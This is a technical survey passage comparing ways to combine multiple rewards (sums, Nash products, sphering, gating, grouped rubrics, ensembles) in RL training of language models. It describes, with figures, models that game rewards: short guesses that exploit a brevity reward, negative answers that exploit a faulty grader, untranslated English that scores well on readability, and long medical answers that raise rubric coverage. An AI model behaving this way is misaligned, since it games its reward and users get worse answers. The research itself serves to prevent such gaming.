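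Lu and Jiang also measured the angles between gradients on MATH-500. The gradients rarely conflicted, and they became nearly orthogonal as training went on. When gradients are orthogonal, Nash-MTL only scales them to length one and adds them, so bargaining could contribute little beyond what a correction for scale provides with less computation. Scaling may do harm when a reward is almost perfect, because its small remaining gradient may be mostly noise, and Nash-MTL enlarges it to the length of the others.

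Accuracy fell under Nash-MTL, even though in theory every update raises all the rewards. That guarantee requires exact gradients and sufficiently small steps. In these experiments, each gradient was estimated from responses to a batch of 32 prompts, so an update that improves accuracy on the batch may reduce it on other problems.

### The covariance law

To explain why a reward falls, Lu and Jiang derive a condition for a single training step. Let s(y) be the combined score of response y, p(y) its current probability, and η the strength of the step. By the earlier formula for the KL-penalised optimum, with β = 1/η, the new probability is proportional to p(y) × exp(η s(y)). For small η this is approximately

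p(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − average s)]

Multiplying by reward rₘ(y), adding over all responses and subtracting the old average gives

change in average rₘ ≈ η × Cov(rₘ, s)

averaged over prompts. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with a higher combined score also tend to have a higher rₘ. A reward therefore rises at first order if it covaries positively with the combined score and falls if it covaries negatively. For a weighted sum, the covariance is

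w₁ Cov(rₘ, r₁) + w₂ Cov(rₘ, r₂) + … + w_K Cov(rₘ, r_K)

The term for rₘ itself is never negative, but the other terms can outweigh it.

The law also applies to the logarithm of the Nash product. Suppose a model is equally likely to write two responses. The first scores 0.20 for accuracy and 0.3 for helpfulness, and the second scores 0.15 and 0.9. With equal weights and a disagreement point of zero, their Nash products are 0.06 and 0.135. Accuracy has a higher marginal value than helpfulness in both responses, but the second response has three times the helpfulness of the first and only a quarter less accuracy. The covariance between accuracy and the log product is −0.010, so average accuracy should fall by about 0.010 when η is 1. The exact fall is from 0.175 to 0.165.

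Under the log product, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies relative to its average gain. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and helpfulness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Accuracy then falls when the correlation between the two is below about −0.25 under the log product, or below −0.10 under the plain sum. It takes a stronger negative correlation to lower accuracy under the log product, but a neglected reward that hardly varies between responses can still fall.

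For pass-or-fail rewards such as those on MATH-500, the log product with a floor is equivalent to a weighted sum under GRPO, so it would not have helped. The plain product is 1 only when a response passes every check, and its covariance with any one check is

P(passes all) × (1 − P(passes this check))

which cannot be negative. No pass-or-fail reward can fall at first order under the plain product, though nothing improves if no response passes everything. Lu and Jiang did not test a response-level product of either kind.

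### What the law leaves unexplained

The law correctly predicted that helpfulness on IFEval was at risk. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the linear sum on 42% of training prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. On MATH-500, however, accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative. The coverage of news summaries also collapsed, although its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. A positive covariance therefore does not guarantee that a reward will keep rising.

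Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the law describing one small step. Another likely reason is that the law treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. On a problem that the model always solves, accuracy does not vary, so its covariance is zero and training can safely favour the shortest solution. The model may then also start answering briefly on problems that need longer reasoning.

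They also offer a theorem about the whole course of training to explain why some models suffer from interference and others do not. It guarantees progress towards the highest combined score when a constant μ is positive, and μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability. However, the theorem's assumptions rule out a positive μ. They cap the probability of every token at 1 − ε, so the best response of L tokens has a probability p of at most (1 − ε)^L, and p/(1 − p) is at most 1/(Lε). With this bound, the positive term in the formula for μ is smaller than the negative one for every length. The theorem therefore does not explain why Qwen3 avoided interference.

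### COVER, a controller for the weights

Lu and Jiang used the covariance law to design a remedy called COVER (an earlier version of the paper presented a similar method as CTWA). COVER trains on a weighted sum of the rewards and tracks a moving average of the covariance between each reward and the training signal. When the average falls below a target, COVER raises that reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, and it adds almost no computation because it needs no separate gradients.

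In single runs on MATH-500, COVER looked effective. With COVER, accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B dropped 4 percentage points from its peak, compared with 20 for the linear sum. On the base Qwen2.5 model, the drops were 4 and 14 points. Repeated runs on the base Qwen2.5 model were less favourable. The table gives averages over three runs for different accuracy targets; the default is 0.15.

| Accuracy target | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Final share of weight on accuracy |
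| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear sum | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 0.959 | 33% |
| 0.15 | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 0.979 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 0.946 | 46% |
| 0.40 | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 0.859 | 74% |

The default target brought no improvement. Higher targets helped but made responses somewhat less concise. The covariance never reached these targets, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A fixed weight of 50% or 70% on accuracy might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang did not test this on MATH-500. On IFEval, they compared COVER with its own average weights held fixed. COVER followed more instructions (0.714 against 0.676) but scored lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

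COVER worked best when a reward declined slowly. On the programming tasks, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 percentage points, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. It failed on the news summaries, where coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, before the weight had risen much. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy. With a target of 0.40, average accuracy after 210 steps was 16%, compared with 31% for the linear sum, though both varied widely between runs.

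A low covariance can also mean that a reward has nothing left to gain. In the safety experiment, harmlessness scored 0.999 throughout, so it barely varied and its covariance stayed near zero. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from a third of the total to about 70%, even though the score had almost no room to improve. This did no damage, since the other two rewards kept improving or stayed at their maximum.

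## Nash welfare after correcting for scale and correlation

COVER changes the weights but not the rewards. *GEOMA* (Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, listed by ICLR in 2026) proposes transforming the rewards before combining them. Covariance sphering first puts the rewards on the same scale and removes the correlations between them. An aggregation rule, such as Nash welfare or a soft minimum, then turns the transformed scores into one advantage for each response. Nash welfare here is therefore a product calculated for each response, not a product of averages over all prompts.

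### Rewards that vary more count for more

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each reward influences GRPO training when developers add the rewards together. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first reward. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

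An experiment compared GRPO with MO-GRPO on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability. After GRPO training, a small Llama model stopped writing Japanese. In one example it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote a clumsy Japanese translation that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, which judged accuracy and readability together, preferred the GRPO model to the original model only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. On the Japanese model Sarashina, GRPO also lowered the accuracy score, but the GRPO model was still preferred to the original model 66% of the time, compared with 76.8% for MO-GRPO.

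A Nash product of the raw scores would not have fixed the Llama example, because it is 0.56 for the English sentence and 0.28 for the Japanese one. Dividing either score by its standard deviation would not change the ranking, because the Nash product is scale invariant. Using raw scores sets the disagreement point at zero, which is far too low for accuracy, since BLEURT gives 0.57 to a text that translates nothing. The Japanese sentence wins only if the disagreement point for accuracy is above about 0.49.

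### Normalising each reward before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises the rewards in the same way and then normalises the sums over the whole training batch. Its main example has two responses to one prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards. The last column adds what GRPO would do with the product of the two rewards.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO on the sum | GDPO, before the batch step | GRPO on the product |
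| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 | −0.71, 0.71 |

Under GRPO, a response that passes both checks gets no more reinforcement than one that passes a single check. GDPO and the product both distinguish these cases, but the product does so only by giving no credit to the response that passes one check.

Liu and colleagues also describe three responses, of which two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. All three total rewards are 1, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be non-zero.

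In tool calling, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses to 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. The mathematics experiments, which used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, are more informative about single-dimension overfitting. Under both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell, so putting the rewards on a common scale did not stop the model from learning the easier one first. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 29.8% before training and ended at 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

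Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. For pass-or-fail scores this is a product, so the total reward becomes

correctness + correctness × length

With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. It also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. Multiplying one pair of rewards inside a sum therefore maintained performance on the hard reward better than reweighting did.

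### One quality counted twice

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. Their Nash products are 0.45 and 0.48, so the second wins. If the developer adds another reward model that gives exactly the same helpfulness scores, the products become 0.405 and 0.288, and the first wins. The two helpfulness models act as one with double the weight, as Kalai's result on copies of the parties implies. A weighted sum has the same problem, but the max-min rule avoids it because a copy cannot change the lowest score.

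Whether the double weight is a mistake depends on what the evaluators represent. Removing it would penalise people for agreeing if the evaluators are two groups of people who happen to agree. But if they are two reward models that measure the same quality, the extra weight is an unintended result of counting that quality twice.

Partial overlap between rewards is common, and developers often create it themselves. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call tools and set every secondary reward to zero when the accuracy reward was zero, which made the rewards correlated. Once the rewards were on a common scale, covariances between them made up 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

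Correlation also affects the size of GRPO's updates. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out that the variance of a sum includes every covariance between its parts, so GRPO divides by a larger number when rewards rise together. The reward with the largest scale can dominate this number, and in their example one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance. They divide by the square root of the summed correlations instead, which leaves the order of responses within a group unchanged. On LeetCode programming problems, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1%, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. Some of this gain may come from a different step size, since correlations have no units and doubling every reward now doubles the advantages.

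### Covariance sphering

Sphering, also called whitening, changes the scores themselves. Let x₁ and x₂ be two standardised scores and Σ the matrix of correlations between them. Sphering multiplies the pair by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix that gives the inverse of Σ when multiplied by itself. If the correlation is 0.8, the new scores are

z₁ = 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂

z₂ = 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁

The sphered rewards are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of one. A response one standard deviation above average on both original rewards gets sphered rewards of 0.75 and 0.75. A response one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second gets 2.24 and −2.24. Sphering shrinks the variation that the rewards share and enlarges their differences.

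For rewards that conflict, such as conciseness and correctness, the effect is reversed. With a correlation of −0.8, the minus signs in the formulas become plus signs. A response that is concise and correct gets 2.24 on both rewards, while one that is concise and wrong gets 0.75 for conciseness and −0.75 for correctness. This is the best case for the method, because Gupta and colleagues object that such trade-offs dominate the training signal under GDPO.

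Sphering removes only part of the double counting. Suppose two rewards are nearly identical, a third is unrelated to them, and the developer adds all three with equal weights. The quality that the pair measures has twice the influence of the third reward before sphering and about 1.4 times afterwards. If the two similar rewards are exact copies, Σ has no inverse, so the developer has to cap the correction.

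Sphering can also give a reward a negative weight, so that training pushes it down. With a correlation of 0.8 and weights of 1 and 0.3 on the sphered scores z₁ and z₂, the weights on the original scores x₁ and x₂ become 1.27 and −0.30. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, for weights a > b, this happens whenever the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 in this example. In a mathematics experiment where the correlation began at about 0.98, they saw the format reward fall from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

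With two equally weighted rewards, sphering the standardised scores before adding them gives the same advantages as adding them directly. The sphered scores z₁ and z₂ sum to 0.75(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the standardised scores, and normalisation removes the factor of 0.75. Any real change must therefore come from the rule that combines the scores.

### Multiplying sphered scores

Standardised scores are already hard to multiply because scores below the group's average are negative. Sphering can give a negative score even to a response that is above average on both rewards. For example, with the formulas above, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5 give z₂ = −0.75.

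In the table, x₁ is helpfulness and x₂ is accuracy, again with a correlation of 0.8. The last column adds 2 to each sphered score before multiplying, a simple way to make most of the scores positive.

| Response | Helpfulness, accuracy | Sphered scores | Product | Product after adding 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good on both | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.56 | 7.54 |
| Very poor on both | −1.8, −1.8 | −1.34, −1.34 | 1.80 | 0.43 |
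| Average help, good accuracy | 0, 1 | −0.75, 1.49 | −1.11 | 4.38 |
| Average help, excellent accuracy | 0, 2 | −1.49, 2.98 | −4.44 | 2.54 |
| Helpful, slightly inaccurate | 1.5, −0.6 | 2.68, −2.01 | −5.40 | −0.06 |

Without the constant, the response that is very poor on both accuracy and helpfulness ranks first, because its two negative scores have a positive product. The constant fixes this but leaves two other faults. A response with excellent accuracy scores lower than an equally helpful one with good accuracy, which violates Pareto optimality, the least controversial of Nash's axioms. The veto also no longer depends on accuracy alone. It excludes the helpful response with an accuracy of −0.6 but not the one with −1.8, because z₂ measures accuracy relative to helpfulness.

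The choice of matrix determines how far each sphered score departs from its evaluator. Many matrices remove correlation, and Olaleye and colleagues use the symmetric one, as in the formulas above, because it keeps each new score as close as possible to its original reward. Here z₂ has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy and 0.45 with helpfulness. Another common choice, based on principal components, would produce one score from the sum of the two rewards and another from their difference, and a veto over that difference would make little sense.

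The abstract of *GEOMA* mentions theoretical guarantees against reward hacking and redundant signals, but it doesn't give their conditions or explain how to handle negative scores. Exponentiating the scores makes them all positive, but the product exp(z₁)exp(z₂) ranks responses by z₁ + z₂, which is equivalent to adding the scores. Replacing negative scores with a small positive value discards the differences among them.

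A soft minimum, the other rule that Gupta and colleagues name, accepts negative numbers. One form is

−(1/k) × log(average of exp(−k zᵢ))

where a larger k brings it closer to the lowest score. *RVPO* shows that it behaves roughly like the average score minus a penalty for variance between the scores. It does not restore the individual veto, however. The lowest sphered score is −2.01 for the helpful, slightly inaccurate response and −1.34 for the one that is very poor on both, so a strict minimum also prefers the worse response.

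A developer who wants to give a particular evaluator a veto can apply it before sphering. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. A response that fails any essential criterion gets a rubric score of zero, which also caps its score from a general reward model. The method then whitens and adds the scores, so the failure lowers the response's total but does not guarantee that it ranks last. *C-MORAL* avoids this problem by multiplying positive scores first and leaving normalisation to GRPO.

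### Results against GDPO

On mathematical reasoning, Gupta and colleagues report an average accuracy 1.5% higher than GDPO's and 1.5 times its token efficiency. If efficiency means correct answers per token, the responses were about a third shorter than GDPO's. They also report better results in tool calling, but the abstract gives no figure. It also omits the number of training runs used to calculate the averages, which matters for a gain this small. In the tool-calling experiments of Olaleye and colleagues, sampling error alone could reach 2.2 percentage points for one model tested on 500 prompts.

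The abstract reports no ablation that separates Nash welfare from sphering. A comparison with GDPO changes both at once, and the results may also depend on whether the developer chose Nash welfare or the soft minimum. Separating the effects of sphering and Nash welfare would require training at least two more models, one on the sum of sphered scores and one on a Nash product of unsphered, positive scores.

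Olaleye and colleagues tested sphering with addition. With three rewards, their method obtained a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, but its accuracy on new prompts was 43.8%, against GDPO's 44.6%. With four rewards, its accuracy was about three percentage points lower than GDPO's. The method also replaced GDPO's normalisation within each prompt with normalisation over the batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sphering.

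Bai and colleagues isolated the effect of whitening on a smaller model from the LongCat family. Adding only whitening to GDPO raised accuracy on AIME from 58.5% to 60.3% and on an instruction-following test from 78.6% to 81.3%, with little change on most other tests. The AIME gain is as large as the whole improvement that Gupta and colleagues report, so Nash welfare need not have contributed to their improvement.

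However, Bai and colleagues used two equally weighted rewards for mathematics and two for instruction following. If the two rewards in a task have equal variance, whitening multiplies every total in that task by the same factor, which only changes how much the task counts in the mixture. Their gains may therefore come from rebalancing the tasks. If *GEOMA*'s mathematics experiments used a single task with two equally weighted rewards, sphering alone would have done almost nothing, and most of the gains would have come from the product or soft minimum.

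## Tests of whether multiplying rewards prevents reward hacking

The most direct test of whether multiplication prevents reward hacking is to train one model on the product of a set of scores and another on their sum. *Multi-Reward Hacking* does this on mathematics problems and also presents a theorem about when training favors the easier of two rewards. In most of its experiments, the product failed about as badly as the sum.

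### Why training can settle for the easier reward

The theorem uses a simple setup with one prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards. The primary reward might be for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward for a short one. The language model can write three kinds of response, which earn the rewards with these probabilities.

| Kind of response | Both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
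| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Serious attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Let f(a, b) be the combined reward for a response that scores a on the primary reward and b on the auxiliary one. The theorem applies if f is symmetric in the two rewards and f(0, 0) < f(0, 1) ≤ f(1, 1), so that earning one reward is better than earning none. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO's average updates then lead the model to write only shortcuts, even if it mostly made serious attempts at first.

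The two kinds of response are equally likely to earn both rewards. Otherwise, the shortcut always earns one reward and the serious attempt only sometimes does, so the shortcut's expected reward is higher by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)]

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, serious attempts are correct 91% of the time and shortcuts 10% of the time. Under the plain sum, shortcuts still earn a higher average reward, 1.10 compared with 1.01 for serious attempts.

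The model assumes a shortcut earns the auxiliary reward every time, which is realistic for brevity or format. It also assumes shortcuts and serious attempts earn both rewards equally often, which is more doubtful. If serious attempts earned both rewards 30% of the time and the primary reward alone 60% of the time, their rewards would sum to 1.2 on average, so the sum would favour them.

### Which products the theorem covers

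| Rule | Neither reward | One reward | Both rewards | Covered by the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Product with a floor of 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | Yes |

The pure product is outside the theorem because it makes earning one reward no better than earning none. This removes the incentive to take shortcuts but doesn't create one to make serious attempts, since both kinds of response have an expected product of η. *Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses this reward pattern as a boundary case, in which GRPO converges on whichever kind was more likely at the start. If η is zero, every product is zero and the model learns nothing.

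Adding a floor makes the theorem apply to the product again, because the theorem depends only on the order of the rewards. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut's advantage in expected reward falls from 0.09 under the sum to about 0.0009 under the product with a floor of 0.01, but GRPO undoes much of this reduction. When no response in a group earns both rewards, the floored products take only two values, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the responses the same advantages as the sum would.

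### The product in training

The experiments trained two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with a reward for correctness and one of two auxiliary rewards. One auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens. The other was for a negative final answer, which imitates a faulty grader because only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. One of the rules for combining the rewards took the lower of the two scores, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

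| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness alone | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Product | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

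With the brevity reward, the models trained on the product and those trained on the sum both ended up writing nine-token guesses. Models trained with trust-anchored gating scored higher even on the product's own measure, with answers that were both correct and short 16.4% of the time on the smaller model and 33.2% on the larger one, compared with 12.5% and 20.5% for the models trained on the product. Training on the product probably led to guessing because the starting models almost never wrote a correct short answer (0.6% and 0.3% of the time). A bare guess was right more often, so guessing raised the product immediately, while a correct but long solution earned nothing.

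Results from two Llama models fit this explanation. The models trained on easier problems, about half of which they could already solve, and multiplying the correctness and brevity rewards kept their accuracy between 55% and 62%. Adding the rewards led the smaller model to give bare guesses, with accuracy below 30%. But training on correctness alone reached 77%, so accuracy was still considerably lower when the two rewards were multiplied.

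The negative-answer reward exposes a different weakness. On the 95% of problems with a non-negative solution, no response can earn both rewards, so the product is always zero and training does nothing to preserve correct answers. The other 5% teach the model to give negative answers, which it can then start giving on every problem. On the 4B model, this lowered accuracy below its starting level. The covariance law's guarantee for products of pass-or-fail scores does not prevent this, because it holds only within a single prompt.

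*Multi-Reward Hacking* also tested the log-sigmoid rule of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues on these pass-or-fail scores. For such scores, the rule is equivalent to the sum, and the models failed in the same way.

### Making one reward a condition for the other

Lowering the weight on the auxiliary reward prevented reward hacking in only one of the four settings above. Suppose none of the eight responses in a group is correct and only one is short. The short response gets an advantage of +2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. Hard problems produce many such groups. A weighted Nash product with a floor has the same problem, since its rewards in this group also take only two values.

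Trust-anchored gating instead gives the auxiliary reward only to responses that earn the primary one, which it calls the anchor. With one auxiliary reward, the formula is

R = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct long answer gets 0.5, a correct short answer gets 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. *Multi-Reward Hacking* proves that, in its simple model, GRPO then converges on serious attempts from any starting point if λ and ρ are above zero and η is below 1.

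This formula is also a Nash product. Dividing 1 + λ × auxiliary by λ gives auxiliary + 1/λ, so the disagreement point is 0 for the primary reward and −1/λ for the auxiliary one. Two of the rules tested are therefore Nash products of the same scores with different disagreement points. Training usually collapsed when both points were zero. When the disagreement point for brevity was −1, accuracy stayed within about five percentage points of training on correctness alone, and solutions were 33% shorter on the smaller model and 44% shorter on the larger one.

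Developers usually choose the anchor based on their knowledge of what matters, but the method also includes a test for choosing it. They train a separate model on each reward for 300 steps and choose the reward that moved its model least, measured by KL divergence per token. The reasoning is that exploiting a reward tends to require behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as always giving the same answer. In the experiments, the auxiliary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test always gave correctness as the anchor.

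However, a small movement does not show that a reward is important. If the starting model already earns a safety reward almost every time, it has little left to learn, and the test might lead to prioritizing that reward over accuracy. The method also needs a single reward that deserves priority over the others, which rules out many cases where evaluators represent people.

### Adapting the weights to the weakest reward

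In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the equal-weight sum favoured short, well-formatted, wrong answers because they earned two of the three rewards, while a correct answer that was too long and in the wrong format earned only one.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, keeps the sum but recalculates each reward's weight during training. The weight is proportional to the product of three factors. The first is larger when the reward's average is below that of the other rewards, the second when its scores vary a lot relative to their average, and the third when it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length both average 0.95. With the default settings, the first factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.51 and each of the others 0.25. The correct answer in the wrong format would then get 2.51 and the short wrong one 0.49. Accuracy would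 have about ten times the weight of format, compared with 4.75 times under the marginal values of Nash welfare.

This method raised average accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 57.6% when the three factors were added instead of multiplied. It also helped when Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer questions with citations, using ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations. Equal weights raised the citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised the citation score to 77.0 and correctness to 65.3.

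The mathematics results also show how much a Nash product depends on its disagreement point.

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Product | Product of gains over the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.559 | 0.256 | 0.564 | 0.081 | – |
| Equal weights | 0.375 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.334 | Excluded, because accuracy fell |
| Adaptive weights | 0.607 | 0.702 | 0.693 | 0.296 | 0.0028 |

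The product is higher for the model that lost a third of its accuracy when the disagreement point is zero, because the model's gains in format and length outweigh the loss. That model is excluded if gains are measured from the starting model instead. Yuan and colleagues did not train a model on either version of the product.

### Criteria that must hold together

Open-ended tasks such as medical advice have no exact check for correctness, so developers often give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria for the response. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on such a reward. On a 100-point scale, coverage, the score on criteria like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness, the score on separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My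 baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying advice to seek care in text.

The proposed alternative sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where to send the patient. A group counts only if the response meets all of its criteria. If qᵢ is 1 when the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and W_k is the total weight of group k, the reward is

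R = [W₁ × (product of qᵢ in group 1) + W₂ × (product of qᵢ in group 2) + …] / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

If the criteria are independent, raising the chance of meeting one of them increases the expected reward in proportion to its group's share of the weight multiplied by the chance of meeting all the others in the group. Improving on an easy criterion therefore adds little reward in a group that the model usually fails.

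The controlled comparison used the same prompts and training algorithm for every version and averaged three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
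| One rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost. The rewritten versions turn each group into a single description and add a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. Length does not explain the difference, because a version of the weighted sum with 42% shorter answers scored only 27.1.

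This is stronger evidence against adding separate criteria than for multiplying them. An overall score from the judge and partial credit each did at least as well as strict grouping. The experiment also doesn't multiply any numbers, since the judge reads a whole group and returns one verdict.

Before training, the researchers edited answers from the starting model and measured how each reward changed. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points and lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. But deleting the most important advice lowered both by less than one point. This may be because many answers already failed another criterion in the same group, so losing that advice could not lower the group's score further.

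The grouped rewards are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing another. This may be why even the best version remained 17 points below the starting model on appropriateness. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, and rewriting the groups recovered 7.5.

### When no response passes everything

Strict rules have a drawback in small groups of samples. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt, and each gets one pass-or-fail score for correctness and another for format. Two are correct but badly formatted, five have the right format but a wrong answer, and one fails both. The table shows their GRPO advantages.

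| Rule | Correct only (2 responses) | Format only (5 responses) | Neither (1 response) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product with a floor | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Trust-anchored gating, correctness first | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The product gives no signal because all eight rewards are zero. Adding a floor gives exactly the same signal as the sum, which reinforces well-formatted wrong answers as much as correct ones. The gated rule is the only one that reinforces just the correct answers.

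If the eighth response had passed both checks, the product would have given it an advantage of +2.65, so how often this problem arises depends on how often the model passes every check. If 5% of responses pass every check, 66% of groups of eight contain no such response, and a group needs 45 responses to have a 90% chance of including one. Adding criteria makes the problem more common, since a model that passes each of ten independent criteria half the time passes all ten in only about one of every thousand responses.

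The model that Yuan and colleagues started from answered AIME problems correctly 26% of the time and used the right format 9% of the time. If the two were independent and every problem were equally hard, 91% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one, but only 17% would contain a correct one in the right format. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merging all criteria into one group gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups. The resulting model matched the others on appropriateness and had slightly lower coverage, so training can work despite losing a fair amount of signal.

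### Evaluators that make separate mistakes

So far, the scores themselves have mostly been accurate. When they are not, one defence is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained to measure the same quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k such scores:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k
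- Variance-penalised: mean − λ × variance of r₁, …, r_k

The experiment used five small reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a much larger reward model as the true measure of quality. A second version reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. When the ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules kept the true score from falling as the number of responses grew, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. All three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

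With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Coste and colleagues did not test multiplying rewards. A constructed example shows how multiplication would compare when one of five reward models makes a mistake. The variance-penalised column uses λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in their experiments.

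| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance-penalised | Geometric mean | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.5 from all five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worse, one score too high | 0.4 from four, 1.0 from one | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Better, one score too low | 0.8 from four, 0.05 from one | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

With the falsely high score, the mean ranks the worse response above the average one, but the product does not. With the falsely low score, the mean ranks the responses correctly and the product does not. A product depends on ratios, and the error in the last row divides one factor by 16, while the error in the row above multiplies one by only 2.5. When scores cannot exceed 1, a falsely high score can raise a decent response's product only a little, but a score near zero can reduce it almost to zero. In a sum, an error of a given size has the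 same effect in either direction.

Training against a score pushes a model towards responses that the evaluators overrate, so false high scores become more common over time. False low scores mainly waste good responses. This difference favours cautious rules when the model can exploit evaluators to get false high scores, and less cautious ones when evaluators often give good responses low scores at random.

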